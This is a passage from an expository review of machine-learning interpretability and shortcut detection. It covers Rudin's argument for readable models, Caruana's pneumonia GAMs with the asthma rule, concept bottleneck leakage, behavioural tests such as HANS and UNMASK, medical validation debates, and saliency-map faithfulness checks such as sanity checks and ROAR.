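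An explanation can be useful without being true, like the highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagine, which help users but don't reflect how the model works. Orgad and colleagues partly address this worry by arguing that a successful intervention is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. Their argument holds for the truck logo, where removing the text-sensitive parts of CLIP had the expected effect, but it is weaker when an explanation only changes how much a user trusts an answer.

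Orgad and colleagues concede that successes are a small part of the literature. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, or omit comparisons with simpler methods. In comparisons of methods for steering language models, prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability tools. Most methods also need access to a model's weights, which companies often withhold for the most powerful systems, and few people outside the field have the expertise to use them. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

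Their demand for comparison with simpler methods also applies to audits for shortcuts, where the obvious simpler method is to break accuracy down by subgroup. In the PubMedCLIP case, anyone who knew the source of each X-ray could have found the fault by comparing two accuracy figures. An explanation is most useful when nobody has recorded the sources or thought to compare them.

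## The case for models that can be read directly

An auditor who inspects a saliency map has to trust the map before drawing conclusions about the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, argue that for decisions such as parole or hospital admission, developers should build models that a person can read. An auditor can then check the model itself instead of an approximation of it.

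Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation, in her usage, is a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. Her argument rests on five claims:

1. An explanation cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the model, and developers could throw the black box away. "Explanations must be wrong," as Rudin puts it.
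2. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases. A user who cannot tell which tenth has no good reason to trust the explanation, or the black box behind it.
3. Matching outputs do not prove matching calculations. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An explanation could reproduce its predictions by using race, which the black box never sees.
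4. A correct explanation can leave out what matters. A saliency map shows where a network is looking but not what it does with that region. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog.
5. A readable model usually costs no accuracy, at least when each column of the data means something by itself.

If all five hold, a developer who explains a black box accepts an unreliable account of it and gains nothing in return. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build.

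Rudin's evidence for the fifth claim includes COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Many different models often score nearly as well as the best one on a finite dataset, and a large, varied set of models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a likely explanation, not a guarantee for any particular dataset. D'Amour and colleagues consider this abundance of good models a hazard because training picks among them by accident, while Rudin thinks it gives developers room to choose one they can read.

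The first claim is true of an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but many audits need to explain much less. "The classifier relies on the source tag" can be true even if nobody can describe the rest of the classifier. Rudin herself writes that an explanation would have been enough to expose a confounder in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. Her argument is stronger when a developer needs to know that a model has no *other* dangerous faults, as Caruana did in the 1990s.

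### The asthma rule

Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature one weight.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a colleague's system for learning if-then rules, which was less accurate but produced output people could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they concluded that the pattern in the records was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admitted them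 at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

A model that had learned this rule might have recommended treating asthmatic patients at home, depriving them of the care that kept them alive. The builders wanted to know how dangerous pneumonia would be without hospital care, but the records showed how patients had fared with the treatment they received.

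Someone who knew medicine found the fault by reading the rule that rated asthmatic patients low-risk. Test scores could not have revealed it, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the model's low-risk ratings for them were correct. Worst-group accuracy would have missed the fault for the same reason, and so would a trial on records from any other hospital that treated asthma aggressively.

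The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received special care. The team therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, even if they were less accurate. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see it and correct it by changing one weight.

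### Reading and editing a curve

Two decades later, Caruana returned to the problem with a type of model that is easier to read than a neural network and more flexible than logistic regression. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted generalised additive models (GAMs) to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. A GAM with added pairs of features has the form

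$$g\big(E[y]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts it to log odds. The constant β₀ is the baseline, and each *fⱼ* is a learned curve for one feature, such as age. Each *fᵢⱼ* covers a pair of features and appears as a heat map. A plain GAM doesn't include these pairwise terms.

A curve's height at a patient's value is the amount that value adds to the log odds. If the baseline risk is 10% (log odds of about −2.2) and everything else is average, being under 50 adds −0.27, which lowers the risk to 7.8%. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises it to 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the risk from 10% to at least 23%. The prediction is the sum of all such amounts, so the curves account for all of it.

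The model with pairs scored an AUC of 0.858 and the plain GAM 0.854, compared with 0.846 for random forests (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched them. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern, and two others showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier and more intensive care. The rule-based system had never revealed these other two patterns.

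A reader can see exactly what such a model does, but not why the data produced that behaviour. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump and that the second might be an artefact, but they warn against treating any curve as causal. Large models are also hard to read in full. Their model for predicting return visits to hospital matched the best black box, but it has 4,456 terms, and nobody is likely to read that many graphs. The paper shows only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Those contributions are exact, but someone who sees only them could miss a dangerous curve elsewhere in the model.

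An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing asthma from the data before training is less reliable, because correlated features such as wheezing could absorb part of the pattern. Caruana recommends keeping suspect variables in the data and editing the finished model. Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want the asthma term left alone.

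Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, an editor for this work, and describe it in *Interpretability, Then What?*. An expert can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or make it rise steadily with the smallest possible change. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which patients the edit affects. A physician and three researchers used it on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump at age 86 and flattened a drop in risk after age 100, which they feared would deny care to very old patients. The last change lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and produced two new false alarms among the 28 patients it affected.

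Accuracy is a poor measure of these edits because the test data contain the same treatment effects as the training data, so a correct repair can lower the score. The right value for asthma also can't be estimated from the records, since they include few if any asthmatic patients who went without prompt care. The edited model assigns asthmatic patients an average risk, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure may be higher. The quality of the repair therefore depends on the expert. When seven data scientists tried the editor on a loan model, five agreed that a lower score for applicants with almost no debt made sense, since these people had little experience with borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One of them worried that users could "add whatever relationship they want."

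### Predicting through named concepts

The claim that models can be readable without losing accuracy is hardest to defend for images and text, where a separate curve for each input would be useless. Unlike age or temperature, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin responds by defining readability separately for each field. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train.

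Concept bottleneck models take a different approach. The model first predicts concepts that people have named, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. A network *g* estimates ten concepts that radiologists use, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a smaller network *f* turns these estimates into a grade. One way to train the two networks together is to minimise the error in the grade plus the error in the concepts multiplied by a weight λ.

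A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct the predicted value, and *f* recalculates the grade. The researchers simulated such corrections with values that radiologists had already recorded. Before any correction, the jointly trained model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. Correcting two concepts reduced the bottleneck models' error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from the ordinary network after training, using simple classifiers on its activations. The typical error in the concepts was 0.68, against 0.53 for concepts read from a bottleneck, which supports building the concepts in from the start.

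Bird photographs were harder to classify. On photographs of 200 species with 112 labelled attributes, the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck did better when the researchers gave each species its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. It then got 48.2% wrong, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with one. But an error rate of 48.2% means that the concepts only reduced the model's reliance on backgrounds and did not eliminate it.

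All of this requires training data with concept labels, which are expensive. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same bird dataset. Lee and colleagues note that concepts chosen for one task also transfer poorly to others. Developers now often use a language model to choose the concepts or an image model to label them.

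To find out what such substitutes cost, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of cartoon robots of two types, which differ in body parts such as the shape of the feet. An ordinary network identified 88% of them correctly. The results for a standard concept bottleneck depended on its concepts:

| Concepts available to the model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
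|---|---|---|
| The ones that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| An incomplete list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The incomplete list, labelled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |

The incomplete list covered only the foot shapes that appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. Correcting the listed concepts cannot add a missing one. Even with the right concepts, the 92.0% accuracy requires a person who makes no mistakes. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting all of them.

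Bottlenecks did much better when the label followed from a strict set of conditions. In a test on completed Sudoku grids, the models could pass uncertain cases to a person but had to be right on 99% of the grids they judged themselves. A bottleneck that checked each row, column and block separately judged 79.8% of the grids itself, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network. The researchers expect a similar advantage in checking official forms, where every required section must be present.

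### Information hidden in a concept

Correct concept values made the robot model worse when the concepts were labelled automatically. The cause is leakage, which occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information other than the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies a person as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for the concept "young".

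*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case. A model predicts concepts such as the tumour's grade from a biopsy, then uses them to recommend a cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for "high grade" when the cancer has spread and 0.7 when it has not. A doctor would read both values as "high grade", and both count as correct, but *f* can learn to recommend different treatments for them. If the doctor confirms the grade by entering 1, the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

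Parisini and colleagues measure this for concept *i* by comparing its predicted values *ĉᵢ* with the true ones *cᵢ*:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H(y)* is the initial uncertainty about the label. A positive score means the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the real concept does. A second score measures how much information concepts contain about each other.

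Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, two models scored 100% on both the concepts and the label. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a final stage trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 points short. The models differed only in λ, which was ten times smaller in the one that fell short.

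One way to prevent this is to train the two stages separately and pass only yes-or-no concepts between them, so that no information can be hidden in extra digits. The model then loses whatever accuracy the hidden information provided. Newer designs pass a whole vector for each concept and often match the accuracy of black boxes. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors leak extra information by design, and that this information is the main source of the gain in accuracy. At least for concept models, some of the accuracy that seems to refute the trade-off comes from information the reader cannot see.

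### Readable models and explanations on the same shortcuts

Rudin's position implies that a readable model should reveal a shortcut more reliably than an explanation of a black box, because saliency maps can be unreliable. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, using the task of detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted one of three shortcuts (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image) in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images.

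Their readable model, Attri-Net, generates a map of the evidence for each disease and feeds the maps to logistic regression. The black box was an ordinary ResNet-50, which they explained with five methods. They measured how much of the shortcut fell within the top tenth of the highlighted pixels, and whether the explanation changed when they added or removed the shortcut. They used only images on which adding or removing the shortcut also reversed the prediction, so they knew the model relied on the shortcut.

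| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Attri-Net (readable model) | Best balance across the three shortcuts; the only method to show the bright lines clearly |
| SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding parts of the image | Best of the five explanations; excellent on tags, weak on bright lines |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction | Behind Attri-Net and SHAP |
| Gifsplanation, which alters the image until the prediction changes | Behind Attri-Net and SHAP |
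| Grad-CAM, a coarse map from the network's late layers | Poor, like gradient-based methods generally |
| Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient | Poor; similar scores whether or not the network used the shortcut |

The comparison gives Rudin modest support. Sun and colleagues tested only one readable model, Attri-Net, after dropping another because it needed lengthy tuning for every experiment. SHAP came close to matching Attri-Net without replacing the black box. Attri-Net is also only partly readable, since a deep network that nobody can follow draws its maps. It was no less prone to shortcuts than the ResNet. Both models' test scores rose as the planted cue became more common, reaching an AUC of almost 1 when every positive image contained it. The readable design made the fault easier to see, but someone still had to look at the maps and recognise it, and Sun and colleagues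 left that step for later experiments with people.

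## The case for testing behaviour instead

Sun and colleagues used only edited images to confirm that their models relied on a planted shortcut, without needing a saliency map or a readable model. Supporters of behavioural testing regard this kind of check as the most direct evidence available that a model uses a shortcut. Testers change the input, or the source of the data, and watch the output. They don't have to trust any account of the model's internal workings, and they can test a system even if its owner keeps the weights secret.

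### The main tests

The simplest test removes a suspected cue to see whether the model depends on it, or inserts the cue where it doesn't belong to see whether it alone can change the model's prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the horse tag. Any edit makes an image slightly unusual, so a careful tester makes a similar edit elsewhere for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches as well as markers. Removal can still miss a shortcut that appears in several places, like the hospital's signature in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

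Deleting words from a sentence often leaves nonsense or changes the right answer. Researchers who work with text therefore use counterfactual edits, which rewrite an example to change one property and keep the rest. The model's prediction should stay the same if the edit removes a cue without changing the right answer, and should change if the right answer does. People can write these edits by hand or generate them from templates, which *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes as effective for targeted tests but brittle.

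A challenge set collects examples on which a suspected shortcut often gives the wrong answer. One called HANS tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In the usual training data, MNLI, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is more likely to follow from it. HANS includes pairs in which the hypothesis uses the same words as the premise but doesn't follow from it, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

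Ravuru and Srivastava trained the language model BERT on MNLI three times and tested it on HANS, where it averaged 52.4%, barely better than guessing. It was right on over 97% of the pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise, but on only 9.5% of those in which the hypothesis reused the premise's words without following from it. A model that simply found HANS hard would have made mistakes on both kinds of pair, so the difference is good evidence of a word-overlap shortcut.

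Validation at another site tests the model on data from a different source instead of changing individual inputs. Researchers don't need to suspect a particular problem beforehand, but many things differ between sites, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found in a review that medical AI studies rarely include this kind of validation.

### Why some doctors prefer validation to explanation

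Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known medical case for behavioural evidence in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They consider a doctor using a heat map to interpret one prediction about one patient. In their example, the map highlights part of a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The region might contain a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and an artery. The map doesn't show which of these affected the prediction, or whether the model responded to a texture produced by the X-ray machine.

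The doctor has to fill this gap, and people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people worse at noticing serious errors and too confident in a model's advice. An explanation also adds a second possible source of error, and developers rarely measure how often explanations are wrong. Validation, by contrast, produces an error rate for the model itself. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing on internal and external data, and oppose requiring explanations for clinical use.

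They object mainly to explanations of single cases. They accept that explanations help developers examine a model's general behaviour, and give the example of a skin cancer model whose heat maps highlighted surgeons' pen marks instead of the lesions. A pattern like that across many images is a reason to investigate the test set, but a doctor can learn very little from one reassuring map.

Validation has also failed to predict whether a product would help patients. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) describes older software for finding breast cancer on mammograms. It did well in preclinical studies, and American screening programmes adopted it widely in the 1990s and 2000s, but it brought no clinical benefit and may have caused harm. The strongest test is a randomised trial that measures what happens to patients. Such trials are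 slow and expensive, so many products reach hospitals without one.

A single outside hospital is also a weak test of how a model will perform elsewhere. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will serve. They recommend testing the model at every hospital before it is used there, and repeating the test as patients and procedures change. Before using the model, a hospital can record its predictions without showing them to doctors, then compare them with the eventual diagnoses. This would catch many failures that one external test misses, though it still wouldn't explain them.

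### Finding and confirming shortcuts in text

Most behavioural tests start with a cue that someone already suspects. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search for cues in text classifiers. For natural language inference, it was tested on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI.

1. **Propose.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it suggests up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example.
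2. **Filter.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. On MNLI, 625 suggestions shrank to 172 distinct patterns, from which the program selected ten.
3. **Screen.** The program looks at examples in which the cue is present but the right answer is not the label the cue usually goes with. Suppose the cue is a negation in the hypothesis, which often accompanies contradiction. If the model answers "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without a negation, it may be relying on the cue.
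4. **Confirm.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the right answer. Code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer without seeing the original label.

The last step measures the change in the probability the model gives to the associated label *y*:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

A cue counts as confirmed if the average probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. The procedure confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and for each model it confirmed the same cues in all three training runs. Five of the ten cues show the range of results. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

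| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability on BERT | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both models |
| A word such as "there" or "is" in the premise, and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
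| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither model |

All ten cues had passed the screen on both models, so only the edits separated the cues that RoBERTa used from the others. Statistics on the training data would not have separated them either, since the cue with the highest odds ratio failed the edit test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses that cue, which seems too strong, because BERT's probability fell about as much as it did for negation and the test had only 27 pairs of examples. By their calculation, a test of that size had roughly a one in three chance of detecting such an effect.

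UNMASK used two film-review datasets as a check. Words such as "terrible" predict a negative review, but they express the opinion the model is meant to detect. UNMASK tested 13 such cues on BERT and confirmed none. A scathing review remains negative without the word "terrible", and BERT's predictions barely changed when such words were removed. This negative result is useful, but it comes from one training run of one model.

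The results for toxic online comments are harder to interpret. UNMASK confirmed all ten of its cues on both models. Six included terms for religious, racial or sexual identity, which are clearly shortcuts if the model treats a mention of a group as an insult. But the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points on BERT, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". By the reasoning Ravuru and Srivastava apply to film reviews, these words are arguably part of what a toxicity model should detect. The edits show that the model responds to insults, but a person still has to decide whether that is a shortcut.

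A reviewer found that only 94 of 100 edits kept the right answer. GPT-4o also removed cues together when they occurred together, so the measured fall can overstate the effect of any one cue. Retraining offers some further support for the findings. Ravuru and Srivastava used the toxicity cues to divide the training comments into groups, then retrained BERT's final layer on equal numbers from each. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same method with groups labelled by hand.

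### Testing drug models at the binding site

In some sciences, experts already know which part of an input ought to matter. Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, use this knowledge to test models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. The drug normally attaches at a small pocket in the protein. For each drug and protein, the researchers alter some of the amino acids in the pocket, then alter the same number elsewhere. If *m* is the median change in the model's output, the reasoning score is

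$$\text{RS} = \frac{|m_{\text{pocket}}|}{|m_{\text{pocket}}| + |m_{\text{elsewhere}}|}$$

A reasoning score above 0.5 means that edits to the pocket had a larger typical effect than edits outside it. Three models predicted binding about equally well, with AUCs between 0.876 and 0.907, but their reasoning scores were 0.414, 0.441 and 0.521, so edits outside the pocket had the larger typical effect in two of them. The model with the highest AUC had the middle reasoning score.

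The comparison is uneven because amino acids in the pocket mostly sit next to each other in the sequence, while those chosen elsewhere are scattered. Scattered edits disturb more separate stretches of the protein, which could affect some models more than others even if none of them uses a shortcut. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and recommend a control with the same layout. Until someone runs that control, the scores show that models with similar accuracy respond differently to edits, but they are weaker evidence about which model uses the right biology.

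### Shortcuts that no available data can expose

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (June 2026), Oh and Jin make a philosophical argument that both explanation and validation have limits. They start with the COVID-19 X-rays. The saliency maps highlighted side markers and cloudy lungs in exactly the same way, so people could tell the markers were spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, so it cannot show whether a feature is spurious, which depends on how the feature relates to the disease.

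Validation fails in a different way. Suppose that sick patients always lie in one position for their X-ray and healthy patients in another, at every hospital that can supply data. Let *g(x)* be 1 if image *x* contains a real sign of disease, and *s(x)* be 1 if the patient is in the position typical of the sick. One model predicts *g* and the other predicts *s*. In every available dataset,

$$g(x) = s(x)\ \text{for every image } x$$

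The two models therefore give the same answer for every patient, so they have the same accuracy, AUC and subgroup results. Data from another hospital can distinguish the models only if the two features disagree for some patients there, however large the dataset is.

Testing the model on a sick patient who lies in the position of a healthy one would show whether it relies on signs of disease or on position. By assumption, the data contains no such patient, so researchers have to create or find one. They could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or find a ward that puts every patient in the same position. Both approaches require knowledge of the disease or the hospital that researchers can't get from the model or its test scores.

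The case is extreme, since real features rarely agree perfectly everywhere. But it shows that behavioural testing has to include deliberate changes to the input, because collecting more data may never produce an example where the features disagree. Explanations could still help. A faithful map would highlight the lungs for one model and the shoulders for the other, distinguishing two models that validation cannot. A radiologist would then have to recognise that the shoulders are the wrong place to look.

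### Who proposes the test

The main reply to those who would rely on behaviour alone is that testers have to think of a feature, such as shoulders in an image, before they can edit it to test its effect. They can't try every edit. An image divided into a grid of 100 squares has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of squares to hide, and hiding squares is only one kind of edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues might never have edited the blue padding around their aeroplane pictures if the relevance maps had not highlighted it.

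Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer Ghassemi and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agree that explanations cannot replace clinical evidence, but call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. Developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins, which is useful because trials are expensive and often fail. Explanations can also suggest which patient characteristics a trial should balance between its groups.

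Cinà and colleagues also defend some explanations of single cases. A highlighted region of an image is ambiguous, but "body mass index" and "glucose" in a patient's record have clear meanings, and a doctor can judge whether they are sensible grounds for a prediction. This fairly limits Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, whose main example is an image, but it doesn't address their worry that people trust explanations too readily.

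UNMASK complicates the reply, because its suggestions came from a language model that read the training examples without examining the classifier's internals. Explanations are therefore only one source of hypotheses. But UNMASK is limited to patterns that fit into a line of code, such as word counts and lists of words, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. For those shortcuts, and for most images, a tester needs another source of hypotheses, and explanations are an obvious candidate.

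The two camps largely agree that a fault suggested by an explanation needs separate confirmation. DeGrave and colleagues used their marker swap to check what the saliency maps had suggested. Ghassemi and colleagues treat a suspicious pattern of heat maps as a reason to investigate further, and Oh and Jin accept explanations as a source of hypotheses that need outside support. The suspected fault can come from an explanation, a language model or a doctor's hunch, and an intervention then tests it.

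Proposals need to be better when testing them takes more time or money. A full UNMASK run on the inference task cost about $10 in language-model fees, so a few false leads hardly matter. Finding a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position could take months, so a hospital would want good reason to suspect positioning before starting the search.

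## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut

An explanation that points to the wrong cue wastes a tester's time, and one that misses the cue the model relies on can lead a developer to release a faulty model. Researchers first tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They later planted shortcuts in training data to test which explanations reveal them and whether people notice the shortcuts.

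### Breaking the model to test the map

One simple check of faithfulness is to damage a model and see whether its saliency maps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both cases. For the linear model *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, for example, the gradient is (*w₁*, *w₂*), so changing the weights always changes the map.

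Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks the outlines in any picture. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help an engineer debug the trained network.

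The signs of the integrated gradients attributions lost all correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible on the map for much longer. Black pixels always get zero attribution when the baseline is black, so a handwritten digit stands out from its black background whatever the weights are. Someone looking at the map could easily conclude that a random network had recognised the digit.

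Passing the check proves little, because even a method that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would produce a new map whenever the weights changed. Failing is more informative, but whether a method fails depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, since they highlighted the right object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights.

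### Removing what the map highlights

Erasure tests check whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined two widely used versions. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of importance and records the probability *p* of the predicted class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, where *r* is the share of pixels removed:

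$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

If the probability stays at 0.9 until 10% of the pixels are gone and then drops to 0.1, the score is 0.18. If it drops only after half the pixels are gone, the score is 0.50, which is worse. For the insertion score, the program instead starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

Unlike overlap with an expert's outline, deletion and insertion scores don't penalise a map for showing that a network relies on the wrong thing. However, partly erased images can contain evidence that the original image didn't. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps also tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so the two scores can rank the same methods differently.

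In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed that the drop in a network's accuracy after pixels are erased can be a misleading measure of how much those pixels matter. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network had failed largely because the altered photographs looked unlike anything it had trained on.

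Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, on three datasets and at every level of pixel removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, was no better than random.

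ROAR can show that the highlighted pixels contain information that the rest of the image can't replace. It is much weaker evidence about what the original network used, because the retrained networks may learn different cues. In the toy hospital, removing the tag would lower a retrained network's accuracy by only two points, because it could use the lungs instead. ROAR would therefore give a poor score to a faithful map of a network that relies on the tag. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant cues are gone.

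ROAR also rewards maps for their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the test. Let *A* be the original map, *Ã* the blurred one, *X* the image, and *Z* the model together with the explanation method. A rule of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Blurring can therefore destroy information about the model but cannot add any. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score from ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. A test on bird photographs suggests why. New networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the researchers removed half the pixels at random, but only 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same total size. Neither choice used any information about a model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad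 tend to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of the regions they select.

### Planted shortcuts in text

In all these tests, nobody knows what the model relies on. When experimenters plant a shortcut, they do know, so they can check whether an explanation points to it.

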